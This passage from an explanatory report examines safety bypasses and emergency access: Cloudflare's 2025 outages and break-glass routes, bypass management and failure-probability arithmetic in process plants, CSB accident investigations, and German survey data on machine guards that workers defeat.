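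The cause was hard to recognise. A new file went out every five minutes, and at first only some database servers produced bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page coincidentally went down too, although it ran on another company's equipment, and this made some staff suspect an attack.

The failure also broke Cloudflare's own login products. Access, which controls who can open a company's internal applications, rejected most new logins until engineers found a partial workaround at 13:05. People who had already logged in could continue. Customers also had trouble logging in to the dashboard where they change their settings, because its login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare test for automated visitors that had stopped loading. A customer who wanted to route traffic around Cloudflare might therefore have been unable to log in to do so.

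The workaround at 13:05 was itself a bypass. It sent Access and an internal storage service through an older version of the traffic software, which had the same fault but with milder effects. Engineers stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare's later recovery plan lists the failure as lasting about two hours and ten minutes. The last services recovered at 17:06.

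Prince listed several remedies that evening, including building more global kill switches to turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once. An existing kill switch triggered the second outage seventeen days later.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall needed to hold more of each incoming request in memory to inspect it, and engineers introduced this change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool wasn't needed at the time and didn't affect customers, so they decided to turn off its test rules with the kill switch.

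The kill switch had worked in earlier incidents, and Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but the program failed when a later line of code tried to read a result object that the rule would have produced. The bug had been there for years. The failure affected only customers on the older traffic software who also used a particular set of firewall rules, but they accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

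The kill switch bypassed the gradual system and sent the change to every server within seconds, at 08:47. Alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. Traffic had recovered by 09:12.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as burned by a system designed to improve reliability. The engineers used a tool built for dangerous rules on a test rule that was merely inconvenient. The test rules weren't harming customers, so there was no emergency to justify the speed, and a slow rollout might have exposed the bug on a few servers first.

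To make this less likely, Joyner and colleagues recommend building one system for distributing changes that can work as fast as any emergency might require, then slowing it down by policy on ordinary days. An emergency release then raises the limits on machinery that engineers use every day, rather than relying on a separate mechanism that may sit unused. Daily use doesn't cover every case, though. Cloudflare had used its kill switch several times, but never on this kind of rule.

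### Repairing the recovery path

Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published on 19 December, that its security systems had kept staff from tools they needed during both outages. Circular dependencies had also made some internal systems unavailable. It is hard to tell how much these problems delayed recovery, because the engineers also spent a long time pursuing the wrong cause in November, and the published timelines don't separate waiting for access from diagnosing the fault.

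Cloudflare explained that it protects its infrastructure with its own security products, so a failure of its network can block access to the repair tools. Only a few people had been able to use its break-glass routes, which reached only some of the tools. The company reviewed what engineers need to see, debug and change the system, and built backup authorisation for 18 key services, supported by emergency scripts and alternative connections. It also now releases most internal settings changes in stages and reverses them automatically if the network's health deteriorates.

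Cloudflare tested the new routes with small teams first, then held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. It did not publish how long participants took to get in or how many failed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the routes worked. Such a drill can reveal a missing permission or a forgotten procedure, but it would have found the December bug only if somebody had tried the kill switch on an "execute" rule.

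Staff need to practice using break-glass access as much as the equipment needs testing. Joyner and colleagues warn that confusion under stress, combined with rarely used tools, can make this access useless even when the technology works. Google reduces the difference between normal and emergency work by adding an emergency mode to the browser extensions its engineers already use. The chapter also recommends setting a minimum period between required exercises and reminding staff when their training or credentials need renewing.

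### How many people should have emergency access

Facebook and Cloudflare drew different lessons from their outages. Facebook judged that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. Cloudflare kept its security requirements but gave more people access. It may have chosen differently partly because it had just had two global failures in under three weeks, which made such failures look less rare, and because many other companies depend on its network to keep their sites running. Neither company published an estimate of how much risk its choice added or removed.

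A simple model with invented figures shows why a handful of people may be too few. Suppose a large outage needs one specialist from each of six teams, and each person is reachable 60% of the time. Suppose also that each holder of emergency access has a 0.5% chance per year of having their credentials stolen, and that all these chances are independent.

| Holders per team | Total holders | Chance that all six teams have someone reachable | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
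|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5% | 3% |
| 2 | 12 | 35% | 6% |
| 3 | 18 | 67% | 9% |
| 5 | 30 | 94% | 14% |
| 10 | 60 | 99.9% | 26% |

If each team has only one person with emergency access, somebody essential is nearly always missing. Having five per team makes a full response likely, but having ten raises that chance by only about six percentage points more and almost doubles the chance of theft. If one generalist could do the whole repair, five people with access in total would give a 99% chance of reaching at least one of them. The right number therefore depends heavily on how specialised the repair is.

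The damage from a theft also depends on what the stolen credentials open. If each team's emergency access covers only its own services, a thief gets roughly a sixth of what a master account would give. But someone has to divide up the access beforehand, and an unexpected failure may affect services across those divisions.

Another option is to require a second person's approval for each use. Barrett and colleagues suggest this for unusual actions that have no established procedure. An attacker then has to compromise two people. However, a second person may be hard to find during an outage, and a junior approver may not feel able to refuse a manager. The protection is also weaker if both people use the same type of centrally managed computer, since an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over the other.

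## Bypassing safety functions in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants often bypass a safety function when nothing dangerous is happening, so that staff can test it, repair it or start the plant, whereas computer engineers mostly use emergency access after something has failed. The hazard that the safety function guards against is still there during the bypass, so the bypass is safe only if something else can provide the same protection.

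A safety instrumented function is an automatic action that takes a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. A sensor takes the measurement, a logic solver (usually a dedicated computer) determines whether action is needed, and a final element, such as a valve, carries out the action. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), India's version of an earlier edition of IEC 61511, treats everything from sensor to final element as one safety system. People can bypass a function at any point in that system, for example by holding the sensor's reading at a set value in software or by feeding compressed air straight to the valve.

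*Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, by Deshpande, a process safety engineer at the oil company TOTAL, describes a safety function that closes the filling line of a gasoline tank when the level gets too high. The tank may overflow and catch fire if an operator sends fuel to it by mistake. TOTAL's assessment assumes that this mistake happens once in ten years and that a fire would kill one person on site. A separate alarm gives an operator the chance to stop the flow first.

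### Why plants need bypasses

A fault in a safety function can stay hidden for years because the function operates only in an emergency, so staff have to test it. But a realistic test of the tank's sensor would close the valve and interrupt the delivery. With the function bypassed, a technician can simulate a high level and check the response while filling continues. A bypass also lets the plant keep running while someone replaces a broken sensor.

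Start-up creates a different problem, because readings that mean danger in normal operation may be unavoidable when the equipment is cold. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* gives the example of a vessel that dries hydrocarbon gas with absorbent granules. Drying produces heat, so a temperature below 110°F means the granules are saturated. If four of the six sensors read below that limit, the safety function shuts the gas off. At start-up all six read below it, and the vessel can't warm up until gas flows.

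Under the manual procedure, operators bypass all six sensors and open the valves by hand. They increase the flow every two minutes and put each sensor back in service once its reading has stayed above 110°F for 20 seconds. If any sensor is still bypassed after ten minutes, they should shut the drier down. They have to track all this while dealing with alarms and unstable readings.

Plants usually defend manual start-ups by saying that they are short and infrequent, and that each process needs its own sequence. Luis Garcia of Siemens replies that start-up is also the most dangerous period, and that a sequence too complicated to automate is unlikely to be easier for a busy operator. In Garcia's automatic start-up for a drier, the operator presses one button. The system suspends the temperature limits for at most ten minutes, then shuts the drier down if it hasn't stabilised. Siemens sells software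 for this, but the argument is sound where engineers know the sequence in advance. Automation helps less when the instruments are new and may be wrongly calibrated.

### How an authorised bypass works

Suppose the level sensor on the gasoline tank seems to have failed during a delivery. The operator must first establish that it has failed, because a high reading may be correct. Under TOTAL's procedure, a history of poor reliability isn't proof. Operators must confirm the fault from other signs, and they may never use a bypass when the cause of a process upset is unknown.

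The operator then requests the bypass. TOTAL's form has fields for the instrument's identification number, the reason, the work order and whether the bypass would leave equipment without pressure relief. If the technician will connect a wire across two terminals, the form also records the cabinet and terminal numbers so that someone on a later shift can find the wire and remove it.

The second edition of IEC 61511 allows a process to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough (clause 16.2.4, quoted in Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky*). Elliott's paper comes from Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software. To do the analysis, staff need to know what the bypassed function prevents and which other protections still work. At many plants that information is only in old hazard studies,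 but TOTAL's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, put it in a database that operators can consult, along with suitable compensating measures for each function.

For the tank, the measures include checking that the fuel is going to the right place, comparing the rise in level with the flow, and watching the level throughout the delivery. If either of the tank's level instruments reports a fault, the operator has to stop filling. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), recommends checking before the bypass begins that any device used as a compensating measure works. If the measure depends on a person, the instructions should specify exactly what to do when an alarm sounds.

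A supervisor then approves the bypass. AIChE warns that pressure to issue permits quickly can lead to a "seems OK to proceed" attitude, and advises against combining a bypass with other unusual process changes. TOTAL's form allows an operator to sign for the shift supervisor once the supervisor knows about the bypass and has agreed to it. This is convenient at night, but it makes the signature weak evidence of how carefully the supervisor considered the risks.

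Physical or electronic controls should keep unauthorized people from applying the bypass. IEC 61511 requires protection such as key locks or passwords, together with effective management. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a booklet from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, adds that staff should not share the passwords openly. According to Elliott, someone can also turn the key switch for the wrong instrument, and the switch may leave no record.

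Operators also need to see when a safety function is off. IEC 61511 lists this status among the information a control-room display may need to show. TOTAL keeps the completed form at the operator's console, and staff report the bypass in writing and in person at each shift change. Under its older paper system, the control-room operator, supervisor and outside operator could each have a copy showing a different status, which is one reason the refinery adopted an electronic form.

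Every bypass needs a time limit. IEC 61511 requires plants to tell operators the maximum time a bypass may last, but lets each plant set that limit. TOTAL allows 60 hours, or five shifts, with space on the form for renewals. A shift supervisor or superintendent can then grant an extension for a stated number of hours. When the extension runs out, the plant has to provide equivalent protection under its management of change procedure, the formal review it applies to modifications. CCPS recommends re-evaluating any bypass that lasts many hours, because nearby conditions may have changed since its approval.

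Removing the bypass can be risky too. If the reading is still above the limit, the safety function will act at once and may shut down the unit. Elliott describes software that keeps the bypass in place in this state. This is useful when the sensor is still faulty, but if the reading is genuine, it prevents a necessary shutdown. After the bypass comes off, someone should confirm that the reading is live and that the function works again, since a technician may have removed the wrong wire.

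TOTAL's procedure doesn't require the risk assessment form for start-up bypasses, on the grounds that the trip has already acted and the start-up procedure has its own controls. This exception is questionable because it requires the least paperwork in the period that Garcia considers most dangerous. It also relies on operators following the start-up procedure, which operators at Bayer did not do before the explosion described below.

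Designers can avoid some bypasses. AIChE suggests fitting spare sensors, so that technicians can repair one while the others still protect the plant, and scheduling tests for times when the plant is already shut down. Where start-up requires a bypass, a timer can restore the safety function automatically.

### How much protection a bypass costs

Engineers measure a safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. The failures that matter most are dangerous and undetected, such as a valve that has stuck open without anybody noticing. Suppose they occur at a constant rate λ, and that a test every T years finds and repairs all of them. Just after a test the chance of a hidden failure is zero. Just before the next one it is about λT, provided λT is small. The average is therefore

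PFD ≈ λT / 2

If such a failure happens once in a hundred years and the plant tests the function every year, the PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. The function would fail in one emergency out of 200.

IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs), each allowing one-tenth the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the level before. SIL 1 covers an average PFD from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001, so a PFD of 0.005 falls within SIL 2.

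Now suppose that the function spends a fraction f of the year in bypass. During that time, the plant depends on the compensating measure, which has its own chance of failing. The effective value is

PFD(effective) = (1 − f) × PFD + f × PFD(measure)

Without a compensating measure, the protection is certain to fail during the bypass, so the last term is f. For 72 hours a year, f is 72 / 8,760, or about 0.0082, which gives 0.9918 × 0.005 + 0.0082 × 1 = 0.013. Three days of bypass move the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1 and account for more than 60% of its chance of failing over the year. With a compensating measure that fails one time in ten, the result is 0.9918 × 0.005 + 0.0082 × 0.1 = 0.0058, and the function stays in SIL 2.

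The table applies this to the gasoline tank, assuming that someone sends fuel to the wrong tank once every ten years. It leaves out the separate alarm, which would make overfills rarer in every row.

| Time in bypass each year | Compensating measure | Effective PFD | Level | Average time between overfills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed | 0.0050 | SIL 2 | 2,000 years |
| 72 hours | None | 0.013 | SIL 1 | 760 years |
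| 72 hours | Fails 1 time in 10 | 0.0058 | SIL 2 | 1,730 years |
| 30 days | None | 0.087 | SIL 1 | 115 years |
| 30 days | Fails 1 time in 10 | 0.013 | SIL 1 | 780 years |

A month-long bypass with a fairly ordinary compensating measure does about as much harm as a three-day bypass with none. Without a compensating measure, 44 hours of bypass a year is enough for this function to lose SIL 2, so a single bypass that used all of TOTAL's 60 hours would exceed that limit.

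The formula assumes that emergencies are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. If all 72 hours fall during start-up, and emergencies are ten times as frequent during start-up, nearly 8% of the year's emergencies occur during the bypass. The effective PFD is then 0.081 with no compensating measure. Even with a measure that fails one time in ten, it is 0.012, which is outside the SIL 2 range.

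It also assumes that the compensating measure works independently of whatever has failed. An operator told to watch the tank level offers no protection if the display takes its reading from the broken sensor. The same operator may fail much more often than one time in ten if they are also managing a difficult start-up.

Testing has a similar cost. Frequent tests find hidden faults sooner, but each may require a bypass. If each test takes a fraction b of a year, with no compensating measure, the effective PFD is roughly

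λT / 2 + b / T

For the same function and a four-hour bypass per test, yearly testing gives 0.0055, quarterly testing 0.0031 and monthly testing 0.0059. Monthly testing is slightly worse than yearly testing because the function spends much more time switched off. Testing while the process is shut down removes the second term, which is a good reason to follow AIChE's advice on scheduling.

This arithmetic is of little use if a bypass leaves no record, because nobody can then know f. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found such a bypass at a plastics factory in Illinois.

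### An air hose that anyone could connect

The Formosa Plastics factory at Illiopolis made PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical. Each reactor had a valve at the bottom for emptying it. An interlock kept the valve shut when the reactor pressure was above 10 psi, because opening it then could release the contents into the building.

But operators needed to open the valve in one emergency. If a reaction began to run out of control, they were to connect the reactor to an empty one, which gave the contents more room and helped to cool them. This could avoid a release to the atmosphere that the company would have to report. The pressure would by then be above 10 psi, so the interlock would prevent the transfer. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, therefore fitted an air hose with quick-connect ends. An operator could detach the valve from its controls, plug in the hose and force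 the valve open. The procedure required a supervisor's permission, but the supervisor did not have to be present.

On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was washing out a reactor and went downstairs to drain it. The CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) concludes that the operator probably turned to the wrong reactor, which stood in the same position in another group of four. That reactor was in use at about 70 psi, so its valve did not open. The operator connected the air hose, probably thinking that the valve was faulty and the reactor held only water. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded. Five workers died, including the operator, so investigators had to reconstruct the events from the positions of the valves and hoses and from interviews with survivors.

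According to the shift supervisor, the operator never asked for permission. By the earlier definitions, the operator defeated a safeguard, like someone taping down the guard switch on a factory machine, except that the plant had supplied the equipment for it. The mistake is easy to understand, because the instruments that showed what each reactor was doing were upstairs and operators on the lower level did not normally carry radios. Formosa had also abolished the post of group leader when it bought the plant in 2002. Group leaders had known when a bypass was appropriate and could usually get the supervisor's permission.

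Nothing in the control room showed that the interlock was bypassed. The operators upstairs probably thought that equipment had failed, and they stayed to relieve the pressure instead of leaving. TOTAL's rule about unknown causes would have required the operator at the valve to find out why it would not open before forcing it.

Borden had recognised the weakness twelve years earlier, when a 1992 hazard study recommended replacing the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key and having supervisors witness every bypass. Borden made neither change. A 1999 review identified the possible consequences of emptying an operating reactor, but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient protection.

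In February 2004, another operator at the plant used the hose without permission and transferred the contents of an operating reactor by mistake. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and were still discussing it when the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

The original design also required one valve to stay shut to prevent one accident and to open to prevent another, an arrangement AIChE advises designers to avoid. A separate valve for emergency transfers might have made the bypass unnecessary, but someone could also have opened that valve by mistake.

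A key alone would not have solved the problem either. Formosa's plant in Delaware City put two locks on each bottom valve. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key, and the cleaning operator unlocked the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. Only the cleaning operator went to the valve, so the control-room operator did not separately check that it was the right one.

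After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants began to require a manager's signature, alternative safeguards and a new evaluation every 24 hours for bypasses. The CSB judged that such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the accident. The physical control seems more important than the policy, since the operator had already ignored a simpler rule requiring permission.

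### A supervisor who had the password

At Sterigenics in Ontario, California, someone with authority approved a safety bypass. The company sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that burns in air at concentrations above 2.6%. The concentration in a sterilisation chamber typically reached about 40%. At the end of a cycle, a vacuum system removed roughly 60% of the gas, and the chamber was then washed repeatedly with nitrogen or air to remove the rest. The door was supposed to open only after these washes, because opening it started a fan that drew the remaining traces into a pollution-control device with an open flame.

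On 19 August 2004, workers were looking for a fault in one of the chambers. According to the CSB's announcement of its findings, a maintenance supervisor authorised technicians to skip the gas washes. The CSB's *Sterigenics* (2006) describes how maintenance staff entered a password that overrode the computer's safeguards and let the door open early. The ventilation system drew an explosive mixture to the flame, and the fire travelled back through the ducts to the chamber, where about 50 pounds of gas exploded. Flying glass from the control-room windows injured four workers. Others might have died if they had been in the sterilisation area.

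WorkCompCentral, a news service on workplace injuries, reported that the supervisor did not understand what the chamber contained. To someone who thought the chamber was safe, skipping the washes would have seemed a harmless way to save time. The CSB criticised Sterigenics for giving the supervisor authority to bypass critical safety systems without making sure the supervisor knew the hazards.

The password restricted the bypass to certain people, but clause 16.2.6 of IEC 61511 also requires operators to understand when each bypass is appropriate. Even a trained supervisor could misjudge which stage the cycle had reached. A monitor that detected an explosive concentration and kept the gas from reaching the flame would have protected the building despite such a mistake, but the plant did not have one.

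### A heater that never got hot enough

At Bayer CropScience in Institute, West Virginia, some operators had bypassed a safety interlock on the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon tank, during earlier start-ups without an accident. The tank broke down the insecticide methomyl in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to partly fill the tank with clean solvent, heat it to 135°C and circulate it before letting in any waste. The hot solvent would then dilute the methomyl and break it down before much could accumulate.

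Three interlocks kept the feed valve shut if the temperature was too low, the pressure too high or the circulation too weak. But operators told the CSB that the heater could only reach about 130°C, so some of them bypassed the temperature interlock when the tank was 5 to 10 degrees below the required minimum and opened the valve by hand. The first methomyl to enter the tank would break down and supply the remaining heat. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) notes that this breakdown had not previously released enough energy to cause an explosion.

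The workaround was therefore fairly safe as long as everything else was normal, and each success made it seem safer, which is how the normalization of deviance can begin. The plant should have repaired the heater or checked whether a lower limit was safe. The plant had a warning similar to the one at the hospital in Porto, where staff kept overriding a list that was probably wrong.

In August 2008, Bayer was restarting the unit with a new control system and a new tank. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock as before, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass. This time nobody had filled the tank with clean solvent or heated it. Equipment faults elsewhere had also raised the methomyl concentration in the waste stream from the normal level of about 22% to as much as 40%. At around 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding this mixture into a nearly empty tank.

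The tank exploded more than 18 hours later, at 10:33 p.m., killing two workers. By then, several other protections had failed. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed had started, so nobody took the sample that would have shown the concentration. Laboratory results from upstream had shown too much methomyl, but staff distracted by other problems did not review them. In the evening, the runaway reaction began to heat the tank. The heater's steam valve was closed, but the temperature rose much as the operator expected, so the operator thought the heater was working.

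Bypassing the two interlocks on the feed valve should have required a password or engineering approval. CSB investigators found that supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems that were troublesome at start-up. Anyone at the console could therefore use the bypasses, with no record of who had done so or why. During the same start-up, operators also used the open login to bypass a high-level trip on a centrifuge that separates methomyl crystals from liquid. They thought the trip was an equipment problem, but the level was high because the methomyl had not crystallised, which was also why too much of it was reaching the residue treater.

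A 1993 explosion in the same unit, under an earlier owner, had killed one worker. Investigators then recommended revising the procedures for bypassing interlocks at times such as start-up. In its 2005 hazard analysis, Bayer noted that operators could make unauthorised changes to the old control system, but it did not recommend better access control. It also assumed that the temperature interlock would prevent a runaway reaction. Because of how some operators started the tank, the interlock was often off when it was most needed. At those times its true PFD was 1, however reliable the sensor and valve were.

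The CSB later recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine deliberate bypassing. The CSB's follow-up, *Status Change Summary* (2017), extends the recommendation to all phases of operation and calls for training the people who lead the analyses. An analyst can examine bypassing by asking operators which interlocks get in their way and then calculating the risk with those interlocks switched off. The CSB (2022) again listed disabled safety interlocks among the safety issues in its investigation of the chemical maker Kuraray America.

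## Defeated guards on factory machines

The plants in Illinois, California and West Virginia had all provided a way to bypass the interlocks that their workers overrode. Many factory machines have no built-in bypass, so when a guard gets in the way of a necessary job, workers make their own. These improvised overrides have no approval, time limit or record, and usually no compensating measure.

An interlocked guard is typically a door with a two-part switch. The position switch is on the machine's frame, and the actuator, which may be a metal tongue, is on the door. Closing the door slides the tongue into the switch, and opening it pulls the tongue out, which stops the machine. If moving parts take time to slow down, a lock can also hold the door shut until the danger has passed.

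The switch detects only whether a tongue, normally fixed to the door, is inserted in it. If a worker leaves a spare tongue in the switch, or unscrews the one on the door and puts it there, the machine will run with the door open. Other workers wire across the switch's contacts or remove the switch.

### What German inspectors found

Much of the evidence on defeated guards comes from Germany's public accident insurers, which also inspect workplaces and whose umbrella organisation is now DGUV. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes two surveys that the insurers ran on metalworking machines in 2004.

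The larger survey asked 940 people, about two thirds of them inspectors or company safety specialists, what share of protective devices were defeated. Their average estimate was about 37%, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide into 14% permanently defeated and 23% temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower figure, just under a third. They know their machines better than visitors do, but they may be reluctant to report a failure in their own area. The figures are estimates rather than counts because the researchers thought that examining some 133,000 companies would occupy the inspectors for years.

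For the smaller survey, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire when they came across a defeated guard, and collected 202 cases. These cases help explain why guards are defeated, because inspectors could ask the operators, who had usually done it themselves. The cases can't show how common the practice is, since the sample contains no working guards and obvious defeats were easier to find.

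Defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of the cases did not require great effort such as making or buying a special tool. The machines were not particularly old; 58% dated from 1995 or later. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own installers or service staff had shown the customer how to defeat the guard, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code.

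Operators most often said that defeating guards let them work faster and see the process better. Roughly 30 to 40% of the machines whose guards workers had defeated for automatic running or setup had no safe way to do the work. The others had one, but workers defeated their guards anyway. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes such cases mainly to poor ergonomics, especially guards that block the view or slow the work.

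Workers who defeat a guard for a particular task often leave it defeated afterwards. In 69% of such cases, they did not restore it for automatic running. About 5% of operators did not know that the guard on their machine was defeated.

Inspectors and safety specialists also rated the danger from the defeated guards higher than operators did, at an average of 4.23 compared with 2.53 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues treat the experts' rating as close to the truth and suggest that operators lose their fear because usually nothing happens. This is plausible, but the study had no accident rates to check either rating against. Suppose a defeated guard injures someone once in 50 years of use. An operator who works with it for five years then has about a 90% chance of seeing no injury, so five years without an injury is weak evidence that the machine is safe.

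### The survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV's research institute later surveyed 839 people from many industries, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, they estimated on average that guards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, with 17.2% defeated temporarily and 10% permanently. The average estimate was 39.6% for woodworking and metalworking companies and 22.4% for the chemical industry.

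Asked when defeating happens most often, 63.3% of respondents named fault clearance, 52.1% setting up and 51.1% repair. In all three jobs, people often need to see the machine move, which a closed guard makes difficult. About 45% of respondents thought that workers defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches through a beam.

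The fall from 37% to 27.2% does not show improvement, because the earlier figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the later one is a share of machines across industries. If a worker defeats one of a machine's four guards, that counts as 25% of the guards but 100% of the machines. More than half of the later respondents believed that defeating had declined over ten years, but this is also an opinion.

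The sample was also self-selected, as DGUV recruited people at trade fairs and seminars and through trade journals and social media advertisements. People who had often seen guards defeated may have been more willing to answer. But respondents can't have known about every defeat, because most are quick to undo before an inspection.

Where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, survey respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also about twice as likely to report that defeating a safeguard had caused an accident (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* reports that the relationship is statistically significant.

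The survey shows only a correlation between tolerant managers and accidents, though tolerant managers may well cause accidents. The question was whether a superior had known about a defeated guard, so a manager who found one and had it repaired might count as tolerant. Managers also commonly learn about a defeated guard because of an accident. Some respondents were outside advisers to several companies, which gave them more chances to have seen both a tolerant manager and an accident. The accident figures cover no fixed period and are not adjusted for the number of workers, so they are not rates in the usual sense.

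Company size may also explain part of the difference. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines were affected, compared with 23.1% in large companies, and more of them said that a manager had known. One of DGUV's figures on small companies must be wrong, because DGUV attributes every answer that accepted defeating guards, 18.6% of the total, to small companies, which supplied only 14% of the respondents.

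### Scoring the incentive to defeat a guard

One milling machine in the 2006 study complied with its safety standard but could not do part of its job with the guard working. Its owner used it to finish large one-off moulds to within a hundredth of a millimetre. The operator had to steer the cutter by hand to a reference point inside a recess in the metal, but couldn't see the point well enough with the door closed. The set-up mode limited the cutter to 50 revolutions per minute when the door was open, and the cutter would break on touching the metal at anything below 5,000. A spare actuator therefore stayed in the door switch permanently.

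DGUV's research institute developed a matrix to find such conflicts, ideally before anyone buys the machine. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) explains the method, which takes each guard separately and lists every task that people do behind it. Someone who knows the machine then judges whether each task is allowed in the operating mode people use for it, and whether they can do it without defeating the guard. If either answer is no, the incentive to defeat the guard is "high" and no further scoring is needed.

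If both answers are yes, the assessor imagines the machine without the guard and scores each possible benefit as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012) lists eleven such benefits, including faster work, greater precision, a better view and less physical effort. In DGUV's matrix, a single + makes the incentive "present", and it is "low" only if every score is 0.

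The table applies a shortened version to the milling machine's door. The last row follows from the study, and the other two are invented.

| Task | Allowed in this mode? | Possible with the guard working? | Faster work | Better view | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic milling | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Changing the cutter | Yes | Yes | + | 0 | Present |
| Finding the reference point | Yes | No | Not scored | Not scored | High |

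DGUV scores the door by its worst task and forbids averaging, so the door's overall score is "high". Each mould took about five hours. If finding the reference point took ten minutes of that, a time-weighted average would make the problem look negligible, even though the spare actuator stayed in place for all five hours.

Apfeld and colleagues considered several remedies. An automatic probe could find the point, but programming it for a single mould would cost too much and might not be accurate enough. A camera could show the cutter with the door closed, but it would get dirty and would not show depth. A special mode could allow limited movement with the door open while the operator holds down an enabling button. This would work only if the reduced speed were still fast enough for the cutter, and the machine would need a new control system, which the owner should have ordered at the start.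 The owner preferred a mode without the button. The researchers thought this more dangerous and wanted the alternatives tried first.

With a suitable mode and an enabling button, both answers in the last row would be yes. The operator might still find the button a nuisance, which would count as a + and leave the incentive "present". That is an improvement, but the method cannot show how much incentive remains because it assigns the same level to a slight benefit and a clear one.

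The matrix also can't predict whether anyone will defeat the guard, which DGUV acknowledges depends on how frustrated people are and what their company tolerates. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a four-company trial of a longer tool whose 72 possible incentives include such factors. One conveyor's interlocked enclosure scored "high" for clearing jams but "moderate" for weekly cleaning, which supports scoring by task. But the tool rated some troubleshooting on a coating machine one level below "high", even though the assessors had recorded that the work required removing the guard. DGUV's two opening questions would have given that task the highest rating.

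### What ISO 14119 asks of designers

The international standard for interlocks on guards is ISO 14119, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). Its clause on minimising the motivation to defeat interlocks covers the design of the whole system and a procedure for assessing that motivation, and then measures that make defeating harder. According to DGUV's *MaSeM*, a page about the web version of the matrix, the standard incorporates DGUV's method.

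The standard also grades actuators by how hard they are to substitute. A low-level coded actuator comes in at most nine variations, so a spare from another machine may well fit. A high-level one comes in more than 1,000 and often uses an electronic tag. Designers can also hide the switch or fix the actuator so that nobody can unscrew it. Because someone may be inside a locked guard, designers can't make every guard as secure as possible, and the standard covers escape and emergency releases.

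In Europe, following the standard is a voluntary way to meet the law. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the British edition with a European amendment of June 2026, explains that once the EU lists the standard in its Official Journal, a machine that follows the relevant clauses is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Directive. The directive requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse. DGUV argues that a machine with a "high" incentive fails this requirement and should not carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration of conformity. The mark alone is not enough assurance for buyers, since about half of the defeated machines in the 2006 study had one.

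### Harder to defeat, or less reason to

Making a guard harder to defeat is usually cheaper than redesigning the machine, and it can sometimes be done on a machine already in use. It should deter people who would save only a few seconds by defeating the guard. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) warns that workers may defeat a guard even when they gain little, if doing so takes hardly any time or material. One easy measure is to use single-use screws, which would keep the actuator on the door. Switch makers supply these screws, but machine makers usually don't fit them.

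A tougher switch would not have helped the mould maker, who would have had to find another way round it or stop making moulds. Designers can solve this by removing the reason to defeat the guard, for example with a safe set-up mode, a larger window or a process that jams less often. But they have to know the tasks in advance, and a change after delivery can be expensive. People may also misuse a new mode by leaving the machine in it during normal production. For rare repairs that no designer foresaw, an authorised bypass with compensating measures, as in process plants, may be more realistic than another mode.

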